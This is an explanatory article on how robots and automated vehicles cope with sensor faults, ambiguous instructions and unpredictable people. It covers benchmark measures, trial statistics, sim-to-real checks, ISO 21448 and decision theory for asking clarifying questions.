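# Robustness of robots and automated vehicles to sensor noise, ambiguous instructions and human behaviour

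## Sensing, instructions and people in a robot's control loop

In robotics, robustness is a machine's ability to keep doing its task acceptably in conditions its builders did not plan for. The term applies to embodied agents, which sense and act in the physical world or a simulation of it, such as factory arms, home robots and automated cars. In ordinary surroundings, these machines face three main problems: sensors return imperfect data, instructions are incomplete or wrong, and people nearby do not behave as the machine's software predicts. Deliberate attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make the machine fail, are a different problem.

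Taioli (2026), in a doctoral thesis on home robots, points out that developers usually train and test embodied agents with perfect perception and clear instructions, both of which are rare in real homes.

Someone might say "bring me the cup" to a kitchen robot with a smear of grease on its camera lens when there are two cups on the table in front of it and a second person is reaching across the table for the salt.

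### Once round the loop

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's work into seeing, thinking and acting. Sensors collect raw data, software combines the data over time into an estimate of the robot and its surroundings, and decisions become motor commands. Each movement changes what the sensors detect next, so the process forms a loop.

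For a robot that takes spoken orders, it helps to divide the control loop into smaller steps. First, the camera delivers an image and the joint sensors deliver angles; grease on the camera affects this step. Software then estimates the scene, turning pixels into a table, two cups and a person's moving arm, each with a position. Next, the software must match the words "the cup" to one of those objects. It can go wrong here because the speaker left something out or because of an earlier mistake, since it can match words only to objects in its estimate. To choose an action, the software must predict where the reaching arm will be in a second, and the prediction is wrong if the person does something else. When the motors finally move, a miscalibrated joint puts the gripper slightly off target, and the motion may startle the person, who pulls back and so changes the next image.

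Describing a robot's control as a single loop is a simplification, because its components can run at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues describe a small drone whose object detector runs about 30 times a second, its 3D map about twice, its path planner about ten times and its flight controller about 200 times. Each uses the newest output available from the others, so parts of the same robot work from data of different ages. If the map updates twice a second, a hand moving at one metre a second can be half a metre from its mapped position before the next update.

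### Three designs, and how an error gets through them

The classical design is a modular pipeline, a chain of separate components. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) gives the bare form. Estimation modules come first and decision modules after them. Each module is a function *f*, so the motor command *u* follows from the true state of the world *x* as

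*u* = *f*ₙ( … *f*₂( *f*₁( *x* ) ) … )

Engineers can compare each module's output with the correct value, and some modules also report how uncertain their output is. If the detector places the cup three centimetres to the left of its true position, the grasp planner will aim the gripper at the wrong place even though the planner itself works correctly. If the detector also leaves out the uncertainty of its estimate, later modules have no way to distinguish a reliable position from a guess. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) lists this propagation of errors among the major weaknesses of pipelines and cites a fatal Tesla crash in which the perception module mistook a white trailer for sky.

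The size of a perception error is a poor guide to its consequences, though. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) distinguishes errors that change how a planner compares its options from errors that do not. Missing an obstacle behind a car that is moving forward may matter little, but missing one in front can cause a crash. *EMPERROR* (2024) fed a learned driving planner realistic imitations of a detector's mistakes and found that even minor ones could lead to unsafe behaviour. The pipeline's advantage is that an engineer can read its intermediate outputs, such as the list of detected cups, and find the module that went wrong.

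In another common design, a language-model planner turns the instruction into a list of steps, and separately built skills such as "go to the table" or "pick up the cup" carry them out. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes SayCan, a well-known system of this kind, which ties the steps the language model proposes to what the robot's skills can do in the situation. In this design, errors pass from one component to the next as text. If the grease has hidden the detail that distinguishes two cups, the scene description may read "two cups, a table, a person", with no sign that anything is missing. The planner may then write "pick up the left cup", and the skill will do so competently even if it is the wrong cup.

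A skill can also fail without any signal reaching the planner. If a cup slips from the gripper and the skill ends, the planner moves on to "carry the cup to the person". Another system, Inner Monologue, addresses this by feeding success detection, scene descriptions and human comments back to the language model. This should catch the slipped cup, but it helps less when a smeared image leads the robot to pick up the wrong cup, since a success detector using the same image may well confirm the mistake. People can at least read the planner's steps, an advantage of layered designs that *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also stresses.

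A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is one neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as a policy

π( *A*ₜ | *I*ₜ, *ℓ*ₜ, *q*ₜ )

The network takes the images *I*, the instruction *ℓ* and the robot's joint state *q* at time *t*, and outputs a chunk *A* of the next several actions. It may not contain a list of cups that someone could inspect. The grease can affect the choice of cup, the arm's path and the gripper's closing at the same time, but an observer sees only the arm going to the wrong place.

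Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs use only the current moment's input. If the reaching arm covers a cup, the cup disappears from the input, even if it was visible a second earlier. The networks can also be slow. RT-2, the model that introduced the term VLA, ran at one to three cycles a second, and OpenVLA, a later open model, ran at about six. Computing actions in chunks hides much of the delay. For example, π0 computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds and controls a robot at up to 50 steps a second. But the later actions in a chunk are still based on an image that is out of date by the time the robot performs them.

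Many systems combine these designs. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes VLAs in which a planning stage passes waypoints to an execution stage. Each waypoint specifies a target posture, a gripper state and a duration. An engineer can inspect the waypoints but cannot see why the network produced them.

### Noise, systematic faults and missing data

A simple model of a sensor reading is

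*z*ₜ = *x*ₜ + *b*ₜ + *n*ₜ

where *x* is the true value, *b* a bias that persists or drifts slowly, and *n* random noise that varies independently from one reading to the next. Sometimes no reading arrives at all. *NeuRIO* (2026), a method for tracking several robots relative to one another, models all of these separately. Its gyroscopes, which measure turning rate, have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians per second, a bias that each sensor acquires at switch-on, and a slow drift in that bias. Other measurements drop out for up to three seconds.

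Averaging removes most sensor noise but not bias. If a robot calculates its heading by adding up 100 gyroscope readings a second for a minute, noise of 0.01 radians per second typically leaves an error of under half a degree, because the positive and negative errors mostly cancel. A constant bias of the same size leaves an error of 34 degrees. In every trial in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026), a larger gyroscope bias of 0.3 radians per second kept a four-legged robot from walking.

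A similar fault occurs in robot arms when a joint's zero position is slightly off. The robot then pairs a correct image with an incorrect measurement of its own posture. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) found that such offsets in the training data did not always hurt performance, but that an offset on the robot carrying out the task severely reduced it.

Missing sensor data is not always easy to detect. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) separates camera faults that alter the image from those that leave no image. Software can easily detect an absent image, but a repeated or late one looks normal, so *Beyond Task Success* (2026) treats lost, substituted and delayed frames as separate conditions. A gap in the data also does more harm when the robot relies heavily on the affected sensor. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for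 Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026), a robot-arm policy trained with inputs randomly removed still depended mainly on vision.

Engineers also classify faults by cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults in cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. A fault in any group may be permanent, intermittent or transient. Grease on a lens falls under environment, but by the strict definition in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, it is not a sensor fault.

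Grease on a robot's camera has features of bias, missing data and noise. The smear stays in one place in the image, like a bias, and where it is thick it destroys detail, so data are missing. As the robot turns its head, the blurred patch falls on first one cup and then the other, so each cup's estimated position jitters as if from noise.

### Ambiguous, underspecified and false-premise instructions

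An instruction is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings in a given scene. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen tasks, gives the example of "Pick up the cup", which may be ambiguous when there are several cups but is clear when there is only one. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four sources of ambiguity: several objects of the named class, a vague adjective ("the large chair"), a direction that depends on the viewpoint ("to the left of"), and a verb with more than one meaning ("deal with the cup").

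An underspecified instruction omits a detail the robot needs to do what the speaker wants. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Move that over there", said without a pointing gesture. "Bring me the cup" is underspecified even with a single cup on the table, if the speaker cares whether the robot empties the cup first, or whether it hands the cup over or sets it down.

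A false-premise instruction assumes something untrue about the scene, for example by asking for the cup when the table is bare. Yeke and colleagues classify that case as "missing referent" and use "false premise" only for requests whose goal is already met, such as turning off a monitor that is already off.

Usage varies much more than this. Ding and colleagues call the two-cups case "instance ambiguity", while *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) classifies the same pattern, a question about "the white cabinet" when there are several, as referential underspecification. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain that inconsistent terms make studies hard to compare. They also treat vagueness separately. For example, "clean this table thoroughly" may specify one table and one task but leave open when the task is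 done.

Keeping the labels separate is useful because each calls for a different response. The robot can settle a choice between two cups by asking one short question, and it can often fill in an omitted detail with a sensible default. If the table is empty, the robot cannot solve the problem by choosing an object or using a default, so it has to report the mistake.

### Variation in people

*A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) covers 80 works on manufacturing and separates differences between users from changes in one user over time. Workers differ in height, hearing, accent and speed of learning, and each worker also tires, gains experience and has bad mornings.

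*COOPERA* (2025) found that individuals' daily routines also varied with their plans, their mood and the weather, and that real people varied more than simulated ones. In short controlled sessions, however, participants followed their usual weekly routine from memory and behaved more regularly. A brief experiment may therefore expose a robot to less variation than a household would.

People also react to the robot itself. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) compared a robot that adjusted to the worker beside it with one that did not. Some participants said the louder, non-adaptive robot stressed or distracted them, and two disagreed about which robot was more predictable. Such reactions are particularly difficult for software that forecasts human movement, because footage of a kitchen without the robot does not show them.

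### How the disturbances combine

Suppose a kitchen has two cups, one holding fresh tea and the other dirty since breakfast. If the robot can see them clearly, "bring me the cup" has one reasonable reading. Through a greasy lens, both cups look like pale blobs, and the instruction has two reasonable readings. Ding and colleagues would call it ambiguous even with a clear view, since both objects fit the noun. By their definition, "the striped cup" is clear when the other cup is plain, but if blur hides the stripes, the robot still can't tell which cup is meant. In both examples, a clean lens would remove the difficulty without any change to the words or the cups.

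Tests of one disturbance at a time can miss failures that appear only when disturbances combine. A robot may cope with a greasy lens when there is one cup on the table, and may always tell two cups apart when the lens is clean. Adding the losses from those two tests would predict no trouble when the lens is greasy and there are two cups. Possenti and colleagues include a category for interacting faults, which they call synergistic, but their catalogue covers only sensors, not speech or people.

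The reaching person limits the time the robot has to work out which cup to take. The robot could ask, but a question and answer take a few seconds, and in that time the person's arm covers one cup and crosses the path to the other. Moving the camera closer for a better look brings the robot towards the person, who may freeze or pull away, and moving it quickly adds motion blur to the smear. Waiting avoids a collision for the moment, but the tea cools, and the speaker may lose patience and come over to fetch it, which puts another moving person at the table.

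## How robustness is measured

Testers measure the robustness of robot arms and cars in basically the same way. They score the machine on a task in ordinary conditions, add a perturbation of stated severity, score it on the same task again and compare the results. For example, a kitchen robot might attempt "bring me the cup" 50 times with a clean lens and 50 times with a measured amount of blur.

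Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, used this method in simulation to test ten VLAs. They varied seven things in LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, including the camera's position, the wording of the instruction and the noise in the image. Other laboratories can repeat such a test only if severity is given as a number. The Gaussian blur, for instance, has five levels, with a standard deviation of 1 at the weakest and 10 at the strongest. The benchmark also sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty, but these depend on how many of four chosen models solved each task, so they would change with a different choice of models. Fei and colleagues also removed tasks that all or most models solved. The remaining tasks distinguish better between models, but they are a poor guide to how often a robot would fail in a home.

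### Scores that disagree

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The absolute drop is the success rate under clean conditions minus the rate under perturbed conditions, and retained performance is the perturbed rate divided by the clean rate. The choice of measure can change which model looks more robust.

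In the LIBERO-Plus tests, sensor noise cut OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 19.3% and UniVLA's from 95.2% to 25.3%. OpenVLA looks more robust by absolute drop, since it lost 57.2 points and UniVLA lost 69.9. UniVLA is slightly ahead by retained performance, since it kept 27% of its noise-free success rate and OpenVLA kept 25%. UniVLA also succeeded more often with noise, which is probably what a buyer cares about. Neither comparison means much without the raw rates, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time with or without noise has no drop and retains 100% of its performance.

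A worst-case score is the lowest result across all the perturbations tested. Wang and colleagues tested six newer models. Across six kinds of non-language perturbation, GR00T-N1.7 averaged 75.1% and FastWAM 70.7%. But FastWAM had the higher worst-case score, 44.7% with a moved camera, while GR00T-N1.7 fell to 38.4% when the robot itself was different from usual. A worst-case score still covers only the perturbations that researchers thought to test.

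All six models scored within 1.6 points of each other on the clean tasks. The Spearman rank correlation between their clean and perturbed rankings was −0.37, on a scale from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the clean ranking would not have helped in choosing among them. Cosmos Policy came second of six on one test that rewords instructions and fifth on another.

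*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark, gives partial credit by dividing the task of putting an object into a container into five equally weighted stages: reach, grasp, lift, move close and place inside. A robot that always drops the object just short of the container would score 0.8 without ever finishing the task. A robot that finishes 70% of the time and otherwise never reaches the object would score 0.7. Partial credit helps show where a robot fails, but in this case it gives the lower score to the robot most people would prefer.

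Tests of automated cars often use other scores. In an open-loop test, trajectory error is the average distance between the path a planner proposes and the path a human driver took in a recording, or the distance between their end points. It is easy to compute, but a planner scores worse for passing safely to the left of a pothole if the recorded driver passed on the right, and a half-metre difference counts the same on an empty road as beside a cyclist. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what happens next, so testers can count collisions per scenario or per kilometre. Collisions on public roads are too rare to be used to compare most software versions, so testers also count interventions, when a person takes over from the car. A nervous safety driver takes over more often, which raises the intervention rate even if the car has not changed.

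When instructions are unclear, a success rate counts lucky guesses as successes, so testers also need to measure how often the robot asks for clarification. They need separate rates for unclear and clear instructions, because a robot that always asks would score 100% on the unclear ones. Even when both rates look good, most of the robot's questions may be unnecessary if few instructions are unclear. Suppose 10 of 100 instructions are unclear, and the robot asks about nine of those and 18 of the 90 clear ones. It asks about 90% of the unclear instructions and only 20% of the clear ones, but two-thirds of its questions are unnecessary.

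### How many trials are enough

Physical trials are slow because someone has to put the cups back each time. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give 10 to 60 trials per setting as typical. Suppose the kitchen robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials with a clean lens and 14 of 20 with a greasy one. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for each true success rate:

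( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 70 to 97% for the clean lens and about 48 to 85% for the greasy lens. The simpler textbook formula fails for extreme scores. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the robot can never fail, while Wilson's formula gives 84 to 100%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends Wilson or exact intervals for rates near 0 and 1 for this reason.

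The overlap between the two intervals does not settle whether the grease mattered. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns against judging by overlap and tests the difference directly. For 18 against 14, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24, so a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if grease made no difference. For 19 against 13, the intervals still overlap, but the p-value is 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

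According to the survey *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level requires about 356 independent trials per policy. For rates of 70% and 90%, the same calculation gives about 62 trials per condition. Many published comparisons use far fewer trials. Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), repeats a warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

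Testing for a difference after 20 trials, then adding more trials if the result is unclear, raises the risk of a false alarm, because each extra test is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. With five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Sequential tests are designed to account for this repeated checking. STEP, a sequential test by Snyder and colleagues, sets a maximum number of trials and spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm across them. After each pair of trials, the tester either declares a winner or continues.

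One of their experiments tested robustness. A two-armed robot cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug, and in 28% with a different towel and mug. Sequential methods detected the difference after 7 to 14 trials per condition, while the original experiment had used 50. These methods still need many trials when success rates are close. When a robot put a carrot on a plate in kitchens with more or fewer distracting objects, its success rates were 59% and 68%, and 100 trials per condition were not enough to establish a difference.

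Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the approach to partial credit. Their test keeps an evidence score *X*, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

*X*ₙ = *X*ₙ₋₁ · ( 1 + ξ ( *r*₁ − *r*₀ ) )

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the progress scores of the new and old policy, each from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight that the test sets from earlier trials. The tester declares the new policy better if *X* reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the chance of *X* ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and progress scores of 0.8 for the new policy and 0.4 for the old one each time, *X* grows by a fifth per pair and reaches 20 at the 17th pair. On existing robot data, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed batch. A tester who cares only about finished tasks should still use success rates,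 because a policy can make more progress without finishing more tasks.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, which robot trials often are not. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, each job starts with any mess left by the previous one, so a whole run should count as one trial. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects rather than grasps, because a hundred grasps of five new cups provide closer to five pieces of evidence than a hundred.

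Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but average scores can still be unstable. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) ran 50 trials of each of 54 task variants and then drew smaller samples from the results. With six trials per variant (324 in total), 95% of the average scores fell between 30.7 and 38.5. A test of that size could easily rank two policies three points apart in the wrong order.

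### Combined perturbations

Fei and colleagues measured how perturbations combine by testing one model, OpenVLA-OFT, on 15 pairs of perturbations, with 2,000 trials per condition. They call their measure the compositionality gap.

Let *s*₀₀ be the success rate with neither perturbation, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with one or the other, and *s*₁₁ the rate with both. Dividing each by their sum *S* gives the share of successes that would come from each condition if all four had equal numbers of trials. The gap is the covariance between the two perturbations among those successes:

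Δ = *s*₁₁/*S* − ( (*s*₁₀ + *s*₁₁)/*S* ) · ( (*s*₀₁ + *s*₁₁)/*S* )

This simplifies to ( *s*₁₁*s*₀₀ − *s*₁₀*s*₀₁ ) / *S*². The gap is zero when the retained performance under both perturbations equals the product of the retained performance under each one alone, and negative when it is lower than that product.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 71.8% of trials with a changed object layout and 71.5% with sensor noise. Without either change, it succeeded in 97.1% of trials in the main test. If the two changes reduced success independently, it would succeed in about 53% of trials with both, but it succeeded in only 44.6%. The success rate was lower than predicted for all 15 pairs of changes. Chi-square tests gave p-values under 0.05 for 12 of the pairs, though only five pass a strict correction for running 15 tests.

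The result depends on the multiplication rule. With a moved camera and sensor noise together, the model succeeded in 36.7% of trials. This is below the 42% predicted by multiplication but above the 32% predicted by adding the two drops, so the combination did more damage than expected under the first rule and less under the second. The joint success rates were low whichever rule is used. For example, the model succeeded in 57.3% of trials with a moved camera alone, 39.1% with a changed starting pose alone, and 19.1% with both.

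### Whether simulated results carry over to physical robots

Most of these numbers come from simulators. To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in it and on a physical robot, then compare the scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation is based on pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap in any such pair, then averages these gaps over all policies. It is zero when the simulator ranks no pair in the wrong order.

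Results for ordinary grasping are good. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 with 752 physical picking trials, though its results for opening and closing things were less certain. Sedlacek and colleagues ran nearly 800 matched pairs of trials with three VLAs and found strong correlations overall and under each of five visual and physical perturbations.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated reconstruction of two real tasks ranked three kinds of policy correctly but underestimated their success rates. That is good enough for choosing a policy, but not for predicting how often it will succeed in the real world.

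Precise tasks are harder to simulate. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.84 once three precision tasks were included. Robots can also behave differently in simulation even when the scores are similar. In one task, the physical robot placed a bowl and spoon on the first try and succeeded every time, while the simulated robot needed repeated attempts to reach an 80% success rate.

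For robustness, a simulator also has to make the right perturbations hurt. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a physical arm, using five VLAs and nine tasks. The rank correlations varied with what the testers changed:

| Simulator | Image and lighting | Object layout | Instruction wording | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
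| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena ranked the five models in the same order as the physical tests when the wording changed, but its ranking under blur, contrast and lighting changes had no relation to the physical ranking. REALM did best overall, with an average of 0.7, which is respectable but weaker support than its developers' own tests suggest. It was the only one of the three to reproduce the physical robot's order of difficulty, in which unseen objects were hardest and image changes easiest.

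The individual figures are rough because each physical result rests on five attempts per task and, with only five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.1. Briefly fine-tuning the models on REALM's simulated scenes raised its average from 0.70 to 0.88, which suggests that part of the mismatch came from unfamiliar images. A simulated test of a greasy lens therefore needs its own check on a physical robot, even if the simulator predicts performance on clean images well.

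### What ISO 21448 asks of a vehicle

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers road vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. One example is a vehicle whose working camera produces misleading images because its lens is dirty. The standard complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions.

Under the standard, a manufacturer must look for functional insufficiencies, such as a specification that omits a situation or a detector with limited performance. It must also look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, such as the white trailer in the Tesla crash mentioned earlier. Foreseeable misuse also counts. The manufacturer estimates the risk, improves the function or restricts where it may operate, and then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer sets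 the numerical targets and has to justify them.

It also divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Perturbation tests help with known hazards. For example, a tester can add fog in steps to find the density at which a detector starts missing pedestrians. Unknown hazards are harder to test because nobody can write a perturbation for a condition they haven't thought of. Varied road driving and randomised simulation can expose some of them, but a high benchmark score does little to show how many remain.

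### Reliable by whose standard

In *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, a position paper for the AAAI conference in January 2026, Kwok, Fernando and colleagues argue that the reliability of robots working among people should not be measured apart from those people, because it has meaning only relative to their goals and expectations. They consider formal verification and ever better end-to-end models a poor fit for interactions that are ambiguous and keep changing. They want robots to maintain an explicit model of the situation and of what people intend, which both person and robot can use and correct as they go.

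The objection is strong when a benchmark uses a single success condition. For example, a benchmark may count the instruction "bring me the cup" as carried out when any cup reaches the person's hand. Someone who wanted the fresh tea but got this morning's dirty cup would disagree, and someone startled by how fast the cup arrived might too. Testing more levels of blur would not reveal either problem.

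Some failures are clear whatever the user expected, such as a robot dropping a cup because there is grease on its lens. Fixed tests are good at finding such failures and at showing whether a new version has fewer of them. They can also include some differences between people, by giving the same words different correct outcomes for different users, or by scoring whether the robot asks what the user means. But they can't follow expectations that change during the interaction. To capture those changes, researchers have to test the robot with people and record their corrections and complaints.

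Kwok and colleagues offer no experiment showing that explicit shared models make robots more reliable. They seem to accept that such a claim would need a test, since their paper describes a question-answering benchmark that some of them built earlier to measure how well a machine understands a collaborative task.

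## Theory of acting on noisy observations, unclear goals and uncertain people

A robot that is unsure which of two cups holds the tea can act on its best guess, look again or ask. Decision theory compares these options by giving each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a penalty or reward. In robotics, the usual framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

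### Updating a belief

Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, define a POMDP by its states *s*, actions *a*, observations *o* and rewards, along with two sets of probabilities. The transition model gives the chance that an action turns one state into another. The observation model gives the chance of each sensor reading in the new state. The robot has no direct access to the state, so it keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every state, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

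*b*′(*s*′) = P( *o* | *s*′, *a* ) · Σₛ P( *s*′ | *s*, *a* ) *b*(*s*) / η

The sum predicts the effect of the action, the factor before it gives more weight to states in which the reading was likely, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the tea is equally likely to be in either cup, and a detector picks the correct cup 80% of the time. Looking does not move the cups, so the sum equals the old belief. If the detector picks the left cup, the belief in that cup becomes 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80%. If a second, independent reading also picks the left cup, the belief rises to 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 94%. If the second reading picks the right cup instead, the belief returns to 50%.

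Whether 80% is enough depends on the stakes. Lauri and colleagues use a textbook problem in which an agent must choose between two doors. Opening the one with a treasure behind it earns a reward of 10, and opening the one with a tiger behind it earns −100. Each listen has a reward of −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the door that seems safe has an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. After two listens that agree, the agent is 97% sure of the tiger's location, and the average reward for opening the door rises to about 6.7. A POMDP policy therefore gathers information when the expected benefit outweighs the reward lost by gathering it. Lauri and colleagues also describe an automated car that slows down at a junction without signals to find out what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and gets through sooner as a result.

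Exact solutions are practical only for small problems. The optimal value is a surface made of flat pieces, and in the tiger problem the worst-case number of pieces grows from 3 to 27 to 2,187 within three steps if the algorithm doesn't discard useless ones. For larger problems, planners simulate a sample of possible futures from the current belief.

Taioli built a planner of this kind for a robot that searches a home for an object. It keeps a probability for each place where the object could be and allows for the detector's error rates, so one false detection doesn't necessarily end the search. The standard algorithm represents these probabilities with a limited sample of locations, and a location that drops out of the sample by chance may never return. Taioli's version draws new samples from every location the robot has not yet ruled out. On average, it raised the success rate by 35% and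 shortened the robot's path by 4% compared with the previous version of the planner.

Cameras make the observation model hard to write down, because there are too many possible images to give each one a probability. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) uses an image classifier's output in place of this model and proves that the belief update matches Bayes' rule if the classifier is perfect. Any error in a real classifier's probabilities carries over into the belief.

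### Errors that repeat

The 94% figure depends on the second reading being independent of the first. POMDPs normally assume this. For example, *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) defines each observation as independent once the state is fixed. But if grease on the lens causes a detection error in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. If the second reading always repeats the first, the robot's belief rises to 94% while its guess is correct only 80% of the time. Five such readings would bring the belief to 99.9%. If there is an even chance that the second reading merely repeats the first, two matching readings justify a belief of 86%.

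A detector's average accuracy does not show whether its errors are independent. A detector that errs at random on a fifth of all frames is 80% accurate, and so is one that is always right in four kitchens out of five and always wrong in the fifth. Ten readings in one kitchen would give a nearly certain answer with the first detector, but would be no more informative than a single reading with the second. Fog can have a similar effect on a car's detector by degrading every frame of a journey in the same way.

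*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) allows for this by giving each new reading some probability of repeating an earlier one, so repeated looks from similar positions add little to the belief. A robot with a greasy lens would do better to turn its camera until the smear no longer covers the cups. It could also treat the lens's condition as part of the unknown state, so that strange readings raise its belief that the lens is dirty, but its designers would need a model of how a dirty lens affects the detector.

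Correlated errors do not always make a robot overconfident. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) studied errors that were correlated across different features of a scene, rather than across repeated readings. The robot had correct probabilities for each feature separately and kept a set of states with a total probability of 90%. Ignoring the correlations made this set up to 4.6 times larger than necessary, but it still contained the true state as often as intended. Relying on only the most likely state worked badly under the same errors.

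### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the robot's best guess is correct. If fetching the wrong cup carries a penalty of 10, acting on the guess has an expected penalty of 10(1 − *p*). If asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and always gets a correct answer, the robot should ask when 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means when 1 − *p* is greater than 0.1.

After one reading from the 80% detector, acting has an expected loss of 2, so the robot should ask. If a second, independent reading agrees, the expected loss falls to about 0.6, so the robot should fetch the cup. If a smeared lens makes the second reading repeat any error in the first, the robot would still calculate 0.6 and act without asking, although the true expected loss is 2.

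People sometimes misspeak, and robots sometimes mishear them. If the answer is wrong with probability *e* and the robot follows it anyway, asking costs 1 + 10*e*. The robot should then ask when

1 − *p* > 0.1 + *e*

With a 5% chance of a wrong answer, for example, the robot should ask only if *p* is below 85%. It loses nothing by following every answer if there are two cups and answers about each are equally reliable. Bayes' rule would favour the robot's own guess over a conflicting answer only if *p* were above 1 − *e*, in which case the question would not have been worth asking.

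The same reasoning applies to any set of questions and actions. For each question the agent could ask, *Value of Information* (2026) averages the value of the best action after each possible answer, then subtracts the value of the best action now and a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts. A question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does.

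*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies this to a robot that has to diagnose its own failures, such as a weak grip or an object that is too heavy. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. If *p* is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is correct, its expected cost is 11 − 10*p* if it acts and 6 − 1.5*p* if it asks. The second formula implies that 80% of answers are correct, 5% are wrong, and 15% leave the robot to rely on its own diagnosis. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking costs 5.4 and acting costs 7.0. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The robot should ask when *p* is below 59%. This threshold rises to 82% if a question costs 1 and falls to 24% if it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask. Because *p* measures the robot's own accuracy,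 a robot with poor diagnosis should ask even about faults that a better classifier could diagnose.

Some systems decide whether to ask based on uncertainty alone. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when the entropy of its belief about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily, which discourages the robot from pestering people. But entropy does not measure how bad a mistake would be. Two identical clean cups give an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options, even though either cup would do. A belief split 95% to 5% has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but if the unlikely option is someone's medicine and a mistake carries a penalty of 100, acting has an expected penalty of 5 and the robot should ask. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes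 that people weigh uncertainty by the penalty for a mistake when they decide whether to ask a clarifying question, so uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious.

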